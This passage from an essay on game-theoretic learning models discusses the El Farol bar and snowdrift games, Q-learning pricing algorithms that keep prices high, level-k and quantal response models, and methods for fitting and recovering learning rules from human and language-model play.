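However, Mori and Johnson told the models to maximise their own payoffs, which the random rule does not do. A model scored 1 if it went and the bar was not overloaded, or if it stayed away and the bar was overloaded, and −1 otherwise. With three agents and one place, going wins only if both others stay away, and staying away wins only if both others go. If everyone uses the same probability, the equilibrium is to go half the time, which overloads the bar in 50% of rounds. With four agents and two places, the equilibrium figure is about 57%. The small models' result is therefore close to that of selfish rational players, while the large models did worse by either standard. Mori and Johnson chose their baseline for safety, and it is a sensible target for someone designing a power grid, but the distance from it doesn't measure how irrational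 the models were.

### The snowdrift game with the same tables

The threshold in the snowdrift game comes from the payoffs, whereas in the bar problem it comes from the size of the bar. Two drivers each gain b if at least one of them clears the road. The work takes c from the payoff of a driver who shovels alone, or c/2 from each driver's payoff if both shovel. *Cooperative behavior in a model of evolutionary snowdrift games with N-person interactions* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2007) gives the equilibrium share of shovellers in a large population whose members meet in random pairs. If r is c/b, the share is (1 − r)/(1 − r/2), which is 89% when r is 0.2, 67% when it is 0.5 and 33% when it is 0.8.

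Agents can also play this game with the minority game's lookup tables, treating whichever action earned more in a round as the winner. The share of shovellers then falls in steps as r rises. The first step is at 75%. If each agent has two random tables, a quarter of the agents have no table that tells them to shovel after any given record, so at most 75% can shovel. When r is below 0.4, the equilibrium share is above 75%, so shovelling always wins. The record then never changes, and the share stays at 75% however low the cost becomes.

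In simulations, the steps tend to smooth out as memory gets longer, but the 75% ceiling comes from the number of tables per agent. Someone who varied only the memory length could miss this. With four tables each, only one agent in 16 would have no table whose output is to shovel, and the ceiling would rise to 94%.

### Pricing programs that learn by trial and error

In the minority game, learners who ignore their own influence lose by it. In a market with few sellers, learners can end up earning more than the usual benchmark predicts. Most of the evidence comes from Q-learning, in which a program estimates the long-run value Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s. After each round, it updates the estimate for the action it took:

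new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × highest Q in the next situation]

The learning rate α sets how strongly the latest result counts, and δ is the weight on future profit. The program usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. For a seller, the action is a price, and the situation may be the prices everyone charged in the last round. A program with no memory treats every round as the same situation.

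In 2020, Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello reported simulations in which such programs set prices against each other. They measured the result as

(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

where competitive profit is what the sellers would earn in the equilibrium of a single round. The programs typically scored between 70% and 90%, after hundreds of thousands of rounds or more of learning. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own price too, and both then gradually returned to the higher level. Profits were lower when the programs gave less weight to the future.

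Patient, fully rational sellers in a game with no last round can keep prices high by threatening to punish anyone who undercuts, so a high score doesn't by itself show a departure from full rationality. It is harder to tell whether the programs have learned such a threat or have simply failed to discover that undercutting is profitable.

The Prisoner's Dilemma can be used to tell these explanations apart if cooperating stands for a high price and defecting for a low one. If both sellers use win-stay lose-shift, undercutting earns 4 and then 1, while keeping the price high earns 3 in both rounds. Undercutting is therefore unprofitable only if 3 + 3δ is more than 4 + δ, so the discount factor δ must be above one half. If prices stay high when δ is zero, or when the programs can't remember past prices, this kind of punishment can't be the reason.

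Incomplete learning can keep prices high even then. Suppose two programs have no memory, put no weight on the future and use a learning rate of 0.15. Both usually charge the high price, which they value at 3, and both value the low price at 1 because they happened to try it in the same rounds. If one program now tries the low price while the other charges the high price, it earns 4, but its estimate rises only to 1.45. It would need seven such trials before it preferred the low price. If it experimented once in 10,000 rounds, that would take about 70,000 rounds, and if it stopped experimenting before then, it would never switch.

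Simulations show that this can happen. In 2008, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that Q-learning firms often learned to restrict their output even when they had no way to punish each other. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes later found that programs that learned only from the prices they had charged settled on prices well above the competitive level, while programs that also worked out what other prices would have earned came much closer to it. In the example, a program of the second kind would update its estimate for the low price in every round and switch after seven rounds.

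In 2022, Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel examined how Calvano and his colleagues' algorithm works and concluded that the results gave no immediate reason for alarm. But both explanations can be right. In 2025, Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji reported both mechanisms among Q-learning programs that traded securities. In some markets, the programs learned to punish aggressive trading. In others, they avoided it because a few bad early results had lowered its estimated value.

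A more direct test is to measure the gain from deviating. A modeller can freeze one program after training and calculate the other's best response to it. If undercutting would raise the second program's discounted profit, that program has not finished learning. If undercutting would be unprofitable because the frozen program responds by cutting its price, the threat of punishment is real, even if nobody intended it. The difference matters for forecasting because better feedback about untried prices should remove high prices caused by incomplete learning but could leave an effective punishment in place.

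### When a few rational agents are enough

Real populations mix people who reason carefully with people who don't, and the careful reasoners can sometimes correct the overall result. John Haltiwanger and Michael Waldman showed in 1985 that this depends on whether an action becomes less or more attractive as more people take it.

In the bar problem, going becomes less attractive as more people go, so rational people can offset the habits of others. Suppose 50 of the 100 people go every week out of habit. If the other 50 are rational and can coordinate, ten of them go, and attendance is 60, the same as if everyone were rational. Even if they can't coordinate and each goes about a fifth of the time, attendance has a standard deviation of about 3, compared with 5 when all 100 people randomise. Rational people can't fully offset the habits of others when more than 60 people go out of habit, because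 the rest can only stay at home. They also have to respond differently from one another, which the crowds in the minority game fail to do.

In the coordination game, an action becomes more attractive as others take it. Suppose 70 of 100 people choose s2 out of habit. Even if the other 30 all chose s1, s1's share would be below one third, so s2 would still give the higher payoff. The rational people therefore choose s2 as well, and everyone earns 1 instead of the 2 they would earn if all chose s1.

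## Fitting the model to how people play

Modellers can give their agents any combination of the limits described so far, and different combinations lead to very different predictions. To find out which limits people have, they have to fit their models to data on human choices.

To fit a model, the modeller usually chooses some games and a record of how people played them, sets part of the record aside, estimates the model's parameters from the rest, and uses them to predict the part set aside. The prediction matters because a model with enough parameters can fit almost any data used to estimate them. When Camerer and Ho used this method on three sets of experimental data, reinforcement learning often fitted the estimation data better than rules based on beliefs, such as fictitious play, but predicted the remaining data worse.

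A modeller can test a fitted model on data left out of the estimation, and the choice of data determines what the test shows. Leaving out later rounds tests whether the model can predict the same people's play as they gain experience. Leaving out whole games tests whether parameters estimated from one game also work in another, which is usually harder.

The modeller also needs to compare the bounded model with equilibrium, the prediction of standard theory, and with a flexible statistical model, such as a neural network trained on the same data. The network's error gives a rough idea of how predictable people's choices are. If it is half as large as the bounded model's, the bounded model leaves out some regularity in how people play. If the two errors are equal, the remaining error may be due to chance.

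### Play without a history

Learning rules make no prediction for the first round unless the modeller supplies a starting point, so first-round play needs its own model. In a popular game for studying it, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, they average 50, and the best guess is about 33. If everyone works that out, the best guess falls to 22, then to 15 with another step of the same reasoning, and so on. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0.

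In the level-k model, each level best responds to the one below, and people stop after a few of these steps. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and guesses 50 on average, a level-1 player guesses 33, a level-2 player guesses 22, and a level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^k.

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran this game with 67 people in four sessions, with a prize of about $13 a round. First-round guesses averaged 36.7. Nobody chose 0, and almost half the guesses were close to 33 or 22. At most a tenth of the players reasoned three or more steps. When Nagel changed the target to half the average, guesses clustered around 25 and 12.5, as the model predicts.

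The best guess, given what the others chose, was about 25. A player who assumed that everyone else was fully rational would have chosen 0 and lost. A low level therefore doesn't prove that someone reasons poorly. A player who guesses 33 may be capable of many more steps of reasoning but expect the others' guesses to average 50.

Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong's cognitive hierarchy model of 2004 changes what players expect of others. Each player best responds to a mixture of all lower levels, weighted by how common they are. The levels follow a Poisson distribution, whose single parameter is the average level. Camerer, Ho and Chong found that an average of about 1.5 fits many games, which puts 22%, 33%, 25% and 13% of players at levels 0 to 3. In Nagel's guessing game, a level-2 player then believes that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1, expects an average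 guess of 40, and guesses 27 instead of 22. The model predicts a group average of 33.5, a little below what Nagel observed.

A parameter that holds across games is useful when there are no data to estimate it from. *General Social Agents* (2025) used the average level from the earlier literature to build a benchmark for 1,500 games without prior human data.

### Errors that cost more are rarer

Level-k players always choose the best response to their beliefs, but real people make errors. In a quantal response model, players make errors that lose them a lot of payoff less often than errors that lose them little, usually according to the logit rule described earlier. In a quantal response equilibrium, players also have correct beliefs about how often the others err.

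This can change the prediction in ways that a fixed error rate would not. Suppose player 1 in matching pennies earns 4 if both coins show heads and 1 if both show tails, while player 2 earns 1 if they differ. In the Nash equilibrium, player 1 still plays heads half the time, because that keeps player 2 indifferent, and player 2 plays heads 20% of the time. In a quantal response equilibrium with a logit sensitivity of 1, player 1 plays heads 72% of the time and player 2 plays heads 39% of the time. The larger prize attracts player 1 to heads, and player 2 responds by playing heads less often, but not by enough to cancel the attraction.

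Modellers can also combine the two ideas by letting level-k players make logit errors and expect errors from the level below.

### What neural networks found in first-round play

*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) compared these models on 93,460 choices in 2,416 two-player games with two actions per player. Each person played 20 games against different opponents and received no feedback between games, so they had little to learn from. The researchers scored each model by completeness, which is 0% for random guessing and 100% for a neural network that predicts choices directly from the payoffs.

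| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Level-1 with errors and risk aversion | 82% |
| Level-2 with errors, risk aversion and separate beliefs about others' errors | 86% |
| The same level-2 model, with error rates and beliefs about errors that vary by game | 96% |
| The same, with the mixture of levels also varying by game | 97% |

Most of the gap between Nash equilibrium and the other models comes from errors, not limited reasoning. In the 2024 preprint of Zhu and colleagues' study, quantal response equilibrium scored 76.5%, although its players have correct beliefs about each other. Level-1, level-2 and level-3 models with the same kind of error scored 77.5%, 76.5% and 75%. These scores hardly distinguish people who reason one step from people who reason all the way to equilibrium but sometimes make errors.

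Nash equilibrium has large squared errors because it often predicts that everyone will choose the same action. If 70% of people choose A, a prediction of 100% has a squared error of 0.09, while a random guess of 50% has an error of 0.04. Across all the games, the average squared error was 0.163 for Nash equilibrium and 0.088 for random guessing. The preprint therefore based Nash equilibrium's completeness only on how closely its predictions rose and fell with people's choices.

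People's error rates depend on the game, which the simpler models did not account for. When the researchers used a network to set the level-2 model's parameters separately for each game, most of the improvement came from the parameter for people's own errors. People chose more accurately when some equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff, and less accurately when the game took more steps of reasoning to solve. An index built from such features explained a third of the variation in estimated error rates. People also took longer over games that scored high on the index and felt less sure of their choices, though both correlations were modest (between 0.2 and 0.25).

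The results held up in a second experiment with 500 new games and about 1,000 new people. The average squared error was 0.016 for the level-2 model with fixed parameters, 0.0081 for the best model with varying parameters and 0.0073 for the plain network. But the researchers generated the new games the same way as the old ones, with two actions, at least one equilibrium in which nobody randomises, and a bonus of at most 50 cents, so the results may not hold in larger games or ones with high stakes.

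*ElementaryNet* (2025) used data from 12 earlier studies to test whether a flexible network needs strategic reasoning to predict how people play. A network designed to be incapable of such reasoning predicted their choices poorly. But when it served as the level-0 player in a model with further steps of reasoning, the combined model did about as well as GameNet, a less restricted network. A modeller who assumes that level-0 players choose at random may therefore mistake errors caused by that assumption for flaws in people's reasoning.

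### Play over many rounds

Nagel's players repeated the guessing game three times, seeing all the numbers after each round, and their guesses fell towards 0. The players could have been learning to reason more deeply, but we would also expect the fall if they kept taking two steps and started from the last round's average instead of from 50. For example, two steps from an average of 37.7 lead to a guess of 37.7 × 4/9 = 16.8. The table compares this calculation with the median guess in each of the four sessions.

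| Session | Round 2: two steps / actual | Round 3: two steps / actual | Round 4: two steps / actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 17.6 / 29 | 12.7 / 14 | 9.0 / 10 |
| Second | 16.8 / 17 | 9.0 / 9 | 4.4 / 3 |
| Third | 14.6 / 18 | 9.0 / 10 | 7.4 / 8 |
| Fourth | 16.2 / 20 | 11.8 / 12.5 | 7.4 / 8 |

Nagel found that two steps of reasoning remained the most common depth throughout, although the share of players taking three rose from 12% in round two to 25% in round four. She preferred a simpler explanation, in which players who had cut their guess too little relative to the previous average cut it more next time, and those who had cut it too much cut it less. About 73% of adjustments went in the direction this rule predicts.

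Longer games are a harder test of learning rules. Erev and Roth (1998), in *Predicting How People Play Games*, collected every experiment they could find with at least 100 rounds of a game whose only equilibrium requires players to randomise, and added one of their own. They simulated each experiment using parameters estimated from the others. Even a reinforcement rule with one parameter predicted play better than equilibrium did, and adding forgetting improved its predictions.

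Because the parameters came from other experiments, the rule could not have outpredicted equilibrium simply by fitting noise. But the size of its advantage depended on the choice of games. Equilibrium predicted much worse in some experimenters' games than in others', so a modeller who collected different experiments could reach a different conclusion. Games with a single mixed equilibrium also can't show whether the rule predicts which of several equilibria people will settle on.

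Camerer and Ho tested experience-weighted attraction against its special cases, reinforcement and belief learning. They generally rejected both in favour of the full rule, though belief models did better in some constant-sum games, where the players divide a fixed total. Critics objected that the rule had too many parameters. Ho, Camerer and Chong responded in *Self-tuning experience weighted attraction learning in games* with a version that has only one. It fixes some of the original parameters and calculates others from the player's experience, so the rule can change as play settles down.

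In *The Economics of Learning Models*, Ho, Camerer and Chong tested the new version on seven games. It predicted play in new games as well as the original rule did, and reliably better than a one-parameter equilibrium model with random errors. That equilibrium model is a fairer benchmark than Nash equilibrium because it allows errors, as the new version does. They also proposed measuring a learning theory by how much more people would have earned by following it.

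### How many rounds back people respond

Estimates of forgetting from the experience-weighted attraction learning model leave the length of players' memory very uncertain. Camerer and Ho usually found that players keep between 80% and 100% of the weight on past payoffs from one round to the next. At 80%, a payoff loses half its weight in about three rounds. At 95%, this takes about 14 rounds, and at 100% the payoff never loses any weight.

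*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) examines which details of the past affect people's choices. It uses records of 411 people playing 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against computer programs with patterns to discover. It compares Nash equilibrium, a version of experience-weighted attraction that learns separately for every combination of the last two rounds, a recurrent neural network, and short programs written by AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and improve code.

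On games not used in the fitting, AlphaEvolve's best program predicted people about as well as the neural network and better than the attraction rule, and all three predicted better than equilibrium did. A simpler program did almost as well as the best one. It values each action according to both players' moves in the last round, averages past payoffs with less weight on older ones, and counts how often the opponent has used each action. It does not record what the opponent tends to do after a particular move. This omission fits how people performed, since they won no more often than chance against the three most complex fixed patterns.

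The simpler program describes an average person, and Wang and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about how people choose. It still shows that a short record of exact moves can exist alongside a long, fading record of payoffs, and a single "memory length" would misrepresent both.

People also rely on simple records in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette asked participants to specify their strategies for games of uncertain length, and reported in 2019 that most chose always defect, tit for tat or grim trigger. Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber found in 2012 that when random errors sometimes changed players' moves, successful strategies did not retaliate after a first defection if the game could support cooperation. Grim trigger and these lenient strategies both require remembering more than the last round, so how much people remember in these games seems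 to depend partly on what is worth remembering.

### When a good fit misleads

Different rules often predict the same choice. After the ten-round coordination history described earlier, fictitious play, reinforcement and regret matching all choose s2. The problem is worse near a mixed equilibrium, where every action earns about the same and most rules therefore predict nearly the same probabilities. Suppose one rule gives heads a probability of 50% and the correct rule gives it 55%. It takes about 600 choices, on average, for the data to favour the correct rule by 20 to 1. If the correct rule gives heads a probability of 80%, about 16 choices are enough. Before collecting any data, a modeller who wants to separate two rules should therefore look for a game in which their predictions differ substantially.

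Differences between people can also look like learning. Suppose half of a group chooses s1 with probability 0.9 in every round, the other half chooses it with probability 0.1, and nobody learns. In the combined data, people choose s1 82% of the time after choosing s1 in the previous round, but only 18% of the time after choosing s2. After three choices of s1 in a row, they choose it again 90% of the time. A reinforcement model would fit this pattern well, even though each person's choices are independent of the past. Nathaniel Wilcox showed in 2006 that, for this reason, estimating one set of parameters for everyone can strongly favour reinforcement over belief learning. Letting the parameters differ between people greatly reduces the bias.

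The model that fits best out of several may still describe people's behaviour poorly. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) fitted learning models to the choices of 67 people and several language models. Each played an employee who decides every round whether to work or shirk, while a computer program decides whether to inspect. The model that fitted people best assumes that players anticipate how their own moves will influence the opponent. When the researchers ran this model on its own simulated history, the simulated employee worked in 35% of rounds, compared with 34% for the real participants.

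The same check failed for the language model DeepSeek under an ordinary prompt. Reinforcement learning fitted its choices best, but simulated agents using the fitted rule worked in 66% of rounds, compared with 1.4% for DeepSeek itself. A rule can predict a player's next choice well from the player's real record, yet produce very different behaviour when each simulated choice depends on earlier simulated ones. Modellers who plan to run simulations should therefore test the model by simulating whole games.

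Sohail and colleagues also estimated players' depth of reasoning in rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned zero, one or two steps ahead about their opponent. GPT-5 adjusted its depth to all three programs, but human participants did so clearly only against the simplest.

Parameters fitted to one game may also fail to carry over to another. Zhu and colleagues found that a single error rate for all games was too high for the easy ones and too low for the hard ones. An estimate from one game therefore reflects both the players and the game, and a modeller needs data from several games to separate the two.

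### Recovering a known rule

Before fitting a model to people, a modeller can test the fitting method on simulated agents whose rule and parameters are known. The agents play the same game as in the real experiment, with the same number of players and rounds. The modeller then fits every candidate rule to the simulated choices and checks whether this identifies the true rule and recovers its parameters. If agents with a δ of 0.5 produce estimates anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, an estimate of 0.5 from real people is weak evidence of how much they learn from payoffs they missed.

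Salmon (2001), in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, ran this check on four methods economists used to identify learning rules, and all four had difficulty telling the rules apart. James and Reagle, in *Recoverability of Parameters from Learning Models*, looked for the cause by simulating bidders who used experience-weighted attraction and measuring how much each parameter affected their attraction to different bids. If a parameter barely changes what agents do, more careful statistics can't recover it from their choices. Ichimura and Bracht (2001), in *Estimation of Learning Models on Experimental Game Data*, analyzed mathematically which parameters the data can identify and proposed a different way to write the model.

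Recovery can work when the experiment distinguishes the candidate models well. Sohail and colleagues report good to excellent recovery for the winning models in their rock-paper-scissors task, which set players against opponents of known depth. But the check only covers the rules the modeller listed, and people may not stick to one rule. In *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games*, Salmon collected additional kinds of data to avoid the weakness of the usual tests, and found support for the idea that people change their decision rule over time.

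Dal Bó and Fréchette could run a similar check on real people because their participants had specified their strategies. They used statistical methods to infer strategies from the round-by-round choices alone, then compared the results with the strategies participants had specified. The two matched fairly well, but only under certain conditions.
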